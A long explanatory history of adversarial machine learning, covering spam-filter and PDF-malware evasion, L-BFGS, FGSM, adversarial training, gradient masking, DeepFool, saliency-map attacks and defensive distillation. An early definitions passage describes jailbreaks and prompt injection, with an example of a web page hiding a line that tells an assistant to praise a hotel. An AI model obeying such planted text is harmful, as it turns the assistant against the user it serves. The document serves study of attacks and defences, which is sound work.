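# Adversarial attacks from image classifiers to language model jailbreaks: the key methods, 2013 to 2026

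## What an adversarial attack is, and the attacks known before 2013

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine learning system fail by giving it an input designed for that purpose. For example, a spammer might reword a junk email until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might alter a photograph of a cat, too slightly for anyone to notice, until a program labels it a dog. The attacker changes only the input, not the system. Tampering with the data from which a system learns is a separate subject, called poisoning. Researchers call the altered input an *adversarial example*. The study of such inputs began in computer security around 2004, expanded to image recognition by deep neural networks in 2013, and since about 2022 has included chatbots and other systems that run on language models.

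### The terms

For most of this history, the usual target was a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the answer. A black-and-white image can be represented as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, and an email as a list of ones and zeros that record which words of a vocabulary it contains. In a neural network, the raw scores are called *logits*, which a last step converts into probabilities. With only two labels, one score is enough, and the answer depends on whether that score is above a threshold.

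Training adjusts this function's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when the model's output is far from a chosen target output. The inputs stay fixed during training. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and adjust the input, using the *gradient* of the loss. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly. Together, these rates form the direction that raises the loss fastest. In an *untargeted attack*, where any error will do, the attacker measures the loss against the correct label and moves the input along the gradient. In a *targeted attack*, the attacker picks one wrong label, measures the loss against that label, and moves the input in the direction opposite to the gradient.

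The change to the input is the *perturbation*, written δ, so that an input x becomes x + δ. Without a limit on δ the exercise would be pointless, since one could simply swap the cat for a dog. The limit is the *budget*, ε, and measuring δ against it takes a *norm*, a measure of size. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, and an attacker changes them to 103, 150 and 196. Then δ = (3, 0, −4), and its size depends on the norm:

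- L0 counts the pixels that change: 2.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel: 4.

This perturbation is within a budget of ε = 4 under L∞ but exceeds it under L2. An L∞ budget allows a small change to every pixel, while an L0 budget allows changes of any size to a few pixels. None of these norms exactly measures what a person would notice.

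Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli (2017) point out that the term "black-box" is slightly exaggerated, because anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what the training data looked like. An attacker without access to the parameters can train a *surrogate model* and attack that instead. The attack *transfers* if the result also works on the real target.

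A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. It can be seen as a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. Developers use *safety training* to teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, writes to get the model to do something that this training or another safeguard forbids. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The user is often the victim. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a web page in which the page's owner has hidden a line telling the assistant to praise a certain hotel. Papers on both kinds of attack report an *attack success rate*, the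 share of attempts that count as successful, but they judge success in different ways, so their rates are not directly comparable.

### Spam filters, 2004 and 2005

Spammers were attacking classifiers well before academics had a name for such attacks. Spam filters of the time were mostly linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight, positive if it was typical of spam and negative if it was typical of honest mail, and added up the weights of the words in a message. Biggio (2025), in a keynote lecture also called *Wild Patterns*, gives an example in which "start" has weight +2, "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each, and "campus" has −4. A stock-market spam with all five positive words scores +6, and the filter treats any score above zero as spam. If the spammer replaces letters in "start" and "bang" with digits, the filter no longer recognizes those words and the score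 drops to +3. Adding "campus" lowers it to −1, so the message gets through, and a human can still read it easily.

This perturbation has an L0 size of 3. A spammer who knows the weights can find it without a search, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, which is the same at every point. The spammer starts with the largest weight.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows everything about it. In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses one for each word added, so it is worth adding up to 20 words. An optimisation procedure finds the set of changes that flips the label and loses the spammer the fewest units. Their data came from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. A standard naive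 Bayes filter, which derives its weights from how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, missed 94 of the 481 before the attack and all 481 after it. They then built a filter that checks whether each incoming message could be a disguised version of a spam message. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. They also let the spammer swap words for synonyms instead of adding words, as attacks on text classifiers did a decade later. The standard filter then missed 408 spam messages, and the adversary-aware one missed 164.

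These results are impressive, but the defence faced an easy opponent, a spammer who used exactly the strategy the filter expected and did not know that the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter take repeated turns, with the spammer only able to add words, the two sides never reached a stable outcome. Once spammers overused an innocent word, the filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate email. Spammers then dropped the word, and it became useful to them again.

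The other weak point was the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and gave the attacker only the filter's yes-or-no answers. Their attacker starts with the spam it ideally wants to send, which the filter blocks, and an honest message, which the filter passes. It treats the honest message as a heavily changed version of the spam and undoes the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal that leaves the message passing. It then tries to replace pairs of changes with a single new one, and stops when nothing more works. For a linear filter that looks only at which words are present, Lowd and Meek proved that the result never needs more than twice the smallest possible number of changes. On filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, it needed at most 50% more changes than the minimum,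 and usually no more than 17% more. In 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the filter, the attack never got started. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median run against naive Bayes took 261,000 queries.

Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for attacks that took less effort. It measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to separate spam from legitimate email.

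| How the attacker picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in public text, rare in spam; no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words that queries turn up | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Best good words that queries turn up | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, probably because so much spam already contained them. The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer misses, but nine well-chosen words were enough to beat it. It gave some words very large weights, and attackers look for such words. A list of these words is an early example of a *universal attack*, a single perturbation that works on many inputs.

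The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was retraining the filter on attacked messages, which is now called *adversarial training*. Before retraining, the maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less spam under attack than it had before the attacks. After retraining, it blocked about as much as it had originally. But the attacker in this test did not query the retrained filter for new words. Lowd and Meek say they assume, "and hope", that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of words.

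### Malicious PDF files and the gradient

All these filters were linear, which seemed a likely cause of their weakness. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, reported what appeared to be good evidence for this explanation. Their detector ignored a PDF file's content and examined its structure, meaning which elements sit inside which others. They tested it with two versions of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. The linear version computes a weighted sum, as the spam filters did. The other version uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It compares a new file with stored training files and combines their "malicious" or "benign" labels, giving less weight to files that are further away, so the boundary can curve.

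To test the linear and RBF SVMs, Šrndić and Laskov took the benign file that the classifier scored as safest and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. They only added features, because removing things from a malicious PDF tends to break it. The linear SVM's detection rate fell to about 50%. The RBF SVM missed 30 files, up from 28 before the attack. (The paper gives the increase as 0.025%, but two in 5,000 is 0.04%.) They said they had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the features that matter lie behind a nonlinear transformation that is "mathematically hard to invert".

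The guess was wrong, and the two of them were among the eight authors of the paper that showed it later the same year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used an attack in which nobody has to invert anything. The attacker only needs to know which way is downhill from the current point. Write g(x) for the classifier's score, positive for malicious. For the RBF machine it is

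g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the xᵢ are the stored files, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious one and −1 for a benign one, αᵢ is the weight of its vote, γ sets how quickly votes fade with distance, and b is a constant. This looks opaque as a whole, but its gradient is a line of school calculus:

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

The attack computes this gradient, takes a small step in the opposite direction, moves the point back to the edge of the budget if the step went past it, and repeats until the score stops falling. It continues past the boundary between the classes to make the classifier as confident in the wrong answer as the budget allows, because a defender can easily catch an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold.

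Following the score downhill may lead the search into a region where the classifier saw no training data and its score means little, or into a local minimum where the file is still classified as malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional "mimicry" term that pulls the search towards regions where known benign files are common.

They tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, using counts of about 100 keywords as features and again allowing only additions. The linear SVM almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. The SVM with an RBF kernel took more additions to fool, but it also failed. Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the search no useful direction. The adversarial examples still existed, and the attack found many of them when it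 used the mimicry term. The same problem recurs often in later work. When a defence causes it, making gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, it is called *gradient masking*.

They also repeated the attack without access to the target's parameters, though the attacker still knew the features and the type of classifier. The attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had trained on, used the target to label them, trained a surrogate on them and attacked the surrogate. Without the mimicry term, evasion was only slightly less likely than with full knowledge. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack too, and the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) cites their work as evidence that it evades PDF detectors under realistic conditions, though less effectively than with full knowledge.

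In Biggio and Roli's view, the copying attack failed in the earlier test because it suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a curved boundary. Its failure didn't show that a better attack would also fail. Researchers should test a defence with an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of that defence, a lesson that those working on images and on language models each had to learn again.

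### Who came first

Many papers on deep learning date the discovery of adversarial examples to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who described them in deep image networks at the end of 2013 and presented the work at a conference in 2014. Biggio and Roli call the 2014 starting date the "primary misconception" about the field. Biggio, who is a party to this dispute, also said in a keynote that deep learning researchers "independently" rediscovered what security researchers had already found.

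The claim is strong on method. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier evasion work covered only linear classifiers and those for which one side of the boundary forms a convex region, which left out neural networks and most kernel machines. Biggio's 2013 paper, which came before Szegedy's, was the first to descend the gradient of a nonlinear classifier within a limit on changes to the input, and to do so through a surrogate classifier. The paper also turned a handwritten 3 into a 7, but it says that the SVM in that experiment had a linear kernel. The keynote later presented the experiment as an attack on a nonlinear SVM. The paper's evidence on nonlinear classifiers comes from its experiments with PDF files.

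By Biggio and Roli's own account, however, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, not to evade anything. The group looked for the smallest change that would alter a label and expected to see the pictured object change, but the change they found was almost invisible. The earlier security work had not predicted this, since a malicious PDF does not have to look like anything, and the 3 altered with the mimicry term looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. It seems fair to credit Biggio and colleagues with the gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, and Szegedy and colleagues with the discovery that deep networks fail on changes people can hardly see. The two groups also set different problems. Biggio's group looked for the most confident error within a fixed limit on the change, while Szegedy's looked for the smallest change that causes any error. Later attacks on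 images use both.

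## L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method, 2013 to 2015

By 2013, deep neural networks had become the best programs for recognising objects in photographs, but it was hard to tell what they had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the usually unstated assumption that if a network classifies an image correctly, it will also correctly classify any image that differs from it by a tiny amount. They searched for the image closest to a correctly classified one that the network would label wrongly.

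### Finding the nearest wrong label

Take an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and choose a wrong label, say "ostrich". The attacker wants the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm that meets two conditions:

- the network labels x + δ an ostrich;
- every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

The ostrich condition is awkward for a search. A label either flips or it doesn't, so as long as the network answers "dog", nothing indicates which way "ostrich" lies. Szegedy and colleagues therefore turned this condition into a cost and minimised

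c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, "ostrich")

while still keeping the pixels in range. The loss falls gradually as the network's probability for "ostrich" rises, so it has a gradient that a search can follow. The constant c is the price of changing the image. If the price is very high, the cheapest choice is to leave the image alone, and the label stays "dog". If it is close to zero, the search reaches "ostrich" but may change the image a lot. The best δ comes from the highest price at which the label still flips.

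The paper specifies the smallest c that works, which can't be right as the formula stands, because lowering c only reduces the penalty on large changes. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, put the constant on the loss instead, where choosing the smallest value that works makes sense. They start from a tiny constant and double it until the label flips. Then they repeatedly test the midpoint between a value that fails and one that works, until the two are nearly equal.

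Each value of the constant requires a new minimisation, which adjusts 784 numbers for a small image of a digit and 146,000 for the photographs that Tabacof and Valle used. L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) performs this minimisation. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, which is a poor guide to how far to move. L-BFGS also compares the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, then uses that estimate to choose the direction and length of the next step. A full record of how the slope changes would need a table of 146,000 by 146,000 numbers, so the method keeps only a short history, 15 steps in Tabacof and Valle's version. "Box-constrained" L-BFGS also keeps each pixel within its permitted range.

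This procedure would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so a smaller perturbation than the one the procedure finds may exist.

### Ostriches and digits

Szegedy and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on every image they tried, for every network. One of their targets was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the paper's best-known figure, AlexNet labels altered photographs "ostrich, Struthio camelus", though a person can hardly tell them from the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. If they measured this as they did for digits, as the square root of the average squared change per pixel, it equals less than two brightness levels out of 255. They chose the examples at random rather than picking the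 most striking ones.

Most of the measurements come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The table shows the average distortion needed to reduce each model's accuracy on its training digits to zero. The linear models compute one weighted sum of the pixels for each possible digit. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training.

| Model | Error on ordinary test digits | Distortion for 0% accuracy |
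|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The two networks with hidden layers were far more accurate on ordinary digits than the weakly penalised linear model, but about as easy to attack. Extreme weight decay more than doubled the distortion an attacker needed, but the resulting model misclassified a fifth of ordinary digits.

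Random noise did much less damage. Gaussian noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, caused error rates of 5% and 4.3% on the two networks. With noise of size 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, accuracy was still 51%. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and a random change almost never falls in a harmful direction.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could amplify a small change. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, nearly 800,000, is an upper bound for the whole network. Such a high bound doesn't prove that small perturbations can change the label, though a low one would have ruled this out.

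### The first evidence of transfer between independent networks

Szegedy and colleagues examined whether the smallest perturbations that fool one network are specific to that network and its training. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three networks, A, B and C. A and B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. C had the same design as A but learned from the other half. The researchers then altered the test digits to fool one network and tested the other networks on them.

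| Test digits | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for A hardly affected C, which misclassified 5.9% of the digits with them and 2.4% with noise. When enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, they caused C to misclassify 43% of the digits, while noise of that size still had almost no effect. The original perturbations probably transferred poorly because the smallest successful perturbation only just crosses the boundary of the network under attack, and another network's boundary lies slightly beyond it.

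Biggio's group had already attacked classifiers through a surrogate, but they had trained it on the target's outputs. Networks A and C shared no training images, and neither was trained on the other's outputs. An attacker might therefore need no contact with the target, as long as both models had learned the same task.

### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do so well on new images when nearly every one had an adversarial example next to it. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" so rare that ordinary test images never land in one, yet so widespread that one lies near every image, as a rational number lies near every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the idea with a rule for telling positive numbers from negative ones that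 is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the rule passes any random test, but every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. They then ask why training would produce such a strange rule. The original suggestion was that deep networks are nonlinear enough for such pockets to form, but the MNIST results already counted against that, since linear models were just as vulnerable.

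A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is the weighted sum w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If an L∞ budget lets the attacker change each pixel by at most ε, the attacker can raise the score most by moving every pixel the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. For n pixels with weights of average size m, the score then rises by εmn.

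An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If a linear classifier gives each pixel a weight of size 0.05 and the attacker changes each pixel by ε = 0.1, each change shifts the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The attacker chooses the signs of the changes so that all the shifts lower the score, for a total of 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. With random signs, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. The attack therefore shifts the score 28 times as much as random noise with the same ε. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, lowering a score of 2 by 3.92 reduces the probability of the correct class from 88% to 13%.

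The advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of pixel values, so for a colour photograph with 150,000 values it would be almost 400. An attacker with an L∞ budget uses every weight, however small, whereas spammers could change only a few words, so they had picked those with the largest weights.

Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers built them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A common unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that close to a given image such a network might behave like a linear classifier, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. This gave them the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

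η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation (δ elsewhere in this history), J is the loss, θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. If the gradient for three pixels is (0.2, −0.01, 0.5), the perturbation is (ε, −ε, ε), so the second pixel changes as much as the others even though it has little effect on the loss.

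FGSM needs only one gradient, whereas Tabacof and Valle's version of L-BFGS allows up to 150 rounds of optimisation for each value of the constant. But FGSM doesn't look for the smallest change or guarantee that the label will flip. Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was built for speed and not to find the best attack.

FGSM produced the most famous picture in the field. Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly. They applied FGSM with ε = 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The result still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

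They also measured error rates on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. "Softmax" in the table means a linear classifier whose final step turns scores into probabilities. In a maxout network, each unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest.

| Data and model | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
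| MNIST, maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST perturbations are visible, since each pixel moves by a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. By the measure that Szegedy and colleagues used, the distortion is 0.25. L-BFGS had needed about a quarter of that to reach 100% error on small networks, though these were not the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested.

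The linear view could also explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, then a perturbation that lines up with one network's gradient should roughly line up with the others'. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits for a maxout network and giving them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network, which compares inputs with stored points. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linearity accounts for a good part of transfer but not all of it.

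The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. The low confidence was, in a sense, a warning that something was wrong. However, deeper RBF networks proved very hard to train. Combining models helped little, as a group of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1%.

### The first cheap adversarial training

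Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training a neural network on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of these examples with the normal training digits and constantly replaced part of the pool with new ones. A small network trained this way misread fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for one trained with weight decay alone. But they did not report how often attacks fooled it, and L-BFGS was too slow for larger experiments.

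Generating a new adversarial example with FGSM takes little more than one extra gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to minimise the average of two losses, one on the original digit and one on its FGSM version, and recomputed the attack against the current network as training went on. Lowd and Meek, by contrast, had retrained their spam filter against a fixed attack.

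Adversarial training reduced error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also improved accuracy on ordinary digits, with the test error of a large maxout network falling from 1.14% to 0.78%, on average over five runs. Networks trained instead on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

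One result in the same paper should have raised doubts about whether the fall to 17.9% showed a real defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues used the original, undefended network to make the adversarial digits, the adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of them, slightly more than when they attacked it directly. An attacker who can see a network's parameters should do at least as well as one who can't, and if they do worse, the gradient is probably misleading.

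In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) later explained how this happens. One-step adversarial training rewards a network for low loss at the single point where the attack lands. A network can achieve this by classifying all the nearby images correctly, but also by having a loss surface that bends sharply close to each training image, so that the gradient there points toward images the network still classifies correctly. The network still misclassifies other nearby images, but the one-step attack doesn't reach them.

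Tramèr and colleagues found such bending in an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had trained on one-step attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, an ordinary classifier was right on 29.5% of images under a one-step attack, and the one trained on such attacks was right on 73.9%. The trained classifier's accuracy was 1.5% under an iterated attack, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Tramèr and colleagues also tried using half the allowed change for a random jump away from the image, then taking a single gradient step. This raised the trained classifier's error to 64.8%, from 26.6% under the direct one-step attack. Adversarial images made on a different, undefended network raised it to 36.3%.

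This is also gradient masking, but here the gradient pointed in the wrong direction, whereas in the PDF experiments the score was flat. The gradient was actually larger than in an ordinary network, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.10.

Kurakin and colleagues found another flaw in the test, which they called "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. On ImageNet, this made one classifier more accurate on attacked images than on untouched ones. The maxout network from 2014 had the same fault, but it affected at most 79 of 10,000 test digits, so it can't explain much of the fall to 17.9%.

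Training on FGSM examples can help when the perturbation budget is small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that the loss is then often close enough to linear for one step to do nearly as well as many. With large budgets, networks trained this way had no resistance to an iterated attack. The 17.9% figure was measured at ε = 0.25, a large budget, and only against a one-step attack.

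### How the two explanations have fared

Adversarial examples occupy regions rather than isolated points, so the comparison with rational numbers is wrong, at least if taken literally. If they were isolated points, a little random noise should be enough to undo them. Tabacof and Valle tested this with 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, adding noise to each image 100 times at every noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to move the images out of the adversarial region. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar when they gradually increased ε for one digit and found that the wrong labels held over a wide range of values.

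The idea that such regions are everywhere has held up better. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that change the labels of more than a hundred photographs at once, each to a different label of the attacker's choice. It uses this result to make a rough estimate that the number of separate, confidently labelled regions around every image has on the order of a hundred digits. The estimate rests on a toy theory, but it suggests that image space is crowded with wrongly labelled regions wide enough to hit.

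The linear explanation was more popular for some years, and Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that it "appears to be true". Tanay and Griffin disagreed. They pointed out that when an image has more pixels, the original score w·x grows along with the change w·δ, so the change gets no larger relative to the score. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave them over fifty times as many pixels. The change per pixel needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits stayed almost the same, at about 0.16. This shows that the number of pixels alone isn't the cause. Enlarging a picture adds little new detail, though, so the experiment doesn't settle what happens with richer images.

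Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. In their toy problem, the left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so its answer changes only if the right half changes color, which would change a person's answer too. They concluded that linearity alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. They argued that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts until it runs close to the data. If it tilts along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the classifier loses no accuracy.

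The most direct test of the linear explanation came from Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network is made up of many pieces and is exactly linear within each one. The paper introduced a way to compute every piece on the line between an image and its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Taken literally, the linear explanation predicts that both images lie on the same piece. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, which makes them more linear than ordinary networks and also counts against the explanation.

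That is strong evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. But the arithmetic behind FGSM still holds. The attack needs clearly more than half of the gradient's signs to be right, but it doesn't need the gradient to stay constant. Suppose 40% of the signs are wrong in the 784-pixel example above. The shift is then (0.6 − 0.4) × 3.92, or about 0.78, still more than five times what random signs achieve. Many small changes can add up even in a network that is far from linear, which probably explains why FGSM works so well although its premise is false.

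Why training produces networks with this weakness is a separate question. One later proposal is that the cause lies in the data, in patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still describes the question as open.

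## Finding the smallest change: DeepFool, saliency maps and Carlini and Wagner, 2015 to 2017

FGSM can show that a network is easy to fool, but it doesn't find the smallest change that would fool it. The size of that change is a natural measure of robustness, useful for comparing networks and testing defences. L-BFGS estimates it, but slowly. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers found better ways to search for the smallest change, and one of these methods broke what was then the most promising defence.

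### DeepFool

With a linear classifier and two classes, the attacker can calculate the smallest change directly, without a search. The boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it runs along the gradient, and the length of that path is the score divided by the gradient's length. If the score is 10 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, the boundary is 10/5 = 2 away. The perturbation δ = (−1.2, −1.6) has length 2 and lowers the score by 10, to 0.

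Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended this to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the current image. There is now one boundary for each wrong label k, at an estimated distance of

(f_now − f_k) / ‖∇f_now − ∇f_k‖₂

where f_now is the score of the current label. The attack computes this for every wrong label and steps to the nearest boundary. Since the real boundary is curved, the step may fall short, so the attack recomputes the gradients and steps again until the label changes. It usually needs fewer than three steps. At the end it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%, so that the image crosses the boundary and doesn't stop on it. The attacker has no say in which wrong label comes out, and nothing guarantees that the perturbation is the smallest possible.

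On a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, the average DeepFool perturbation was 20% of the image's L2 length, compared with 25% for L-BFGS and 100% for FGSM. DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds. Measuring by L2 slightly disadvantages FGSM, which limits the L∞ size of a perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapted DeepFool to L∞ and measured by that norm, its perturbations were still only a third to a half the size of FGSM's on four networks.

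They also showed that testing with a weak attack can mislead a defender. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM images and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overestimated the benefit of the training and missed an early loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Changing only a few pixels

DeepFool changes nearly every pixel slightly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) aimed to change as few pixels as possible, which means keeping the L0 norm of the change small. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives how fast each class's score changes as each pixel gets brighter.

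The attack takes two numbers for each pixel from this table: α, the effect on the target class, and β, the combined effect on all the other classes. A useful pixel has a positive α and a negative β, and the larger the product −αβ, the better. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs by adding their values. For example, a pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 fails, and so does one with α = −0.5 and β = −6, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meets both conditions. The attack turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the table and repeats. It stops when the network gives the target label or when it has changed 112 of the 784 pixels, and it never reverses a change.

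The attack reached the chosen label in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts on MNIST digits, and the successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. The white specks are easy to see, but people recruited online still read 90% of the altered digits correctly when no more than about 14% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95% of the originals.

### Defensive distillation

The same group then proposed a defence. It relies on the *softmax*, the last step of a classifier, which turns logits into probabilities. The probability of class i is

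pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the z's are the logits and T, the *temperature*, is normally 1. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 then give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. At T = 10 the same logits give 40%, 33% and 27%.

Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had a network imitate another of the same size:

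1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. For a badly written 7, these might be 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, using these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

The softened labels contain information about which classes look alike. Papernot and colleagues hoped training on these labels would stop the network from fitting each training image too tightly, so that its output would change less for similar images.

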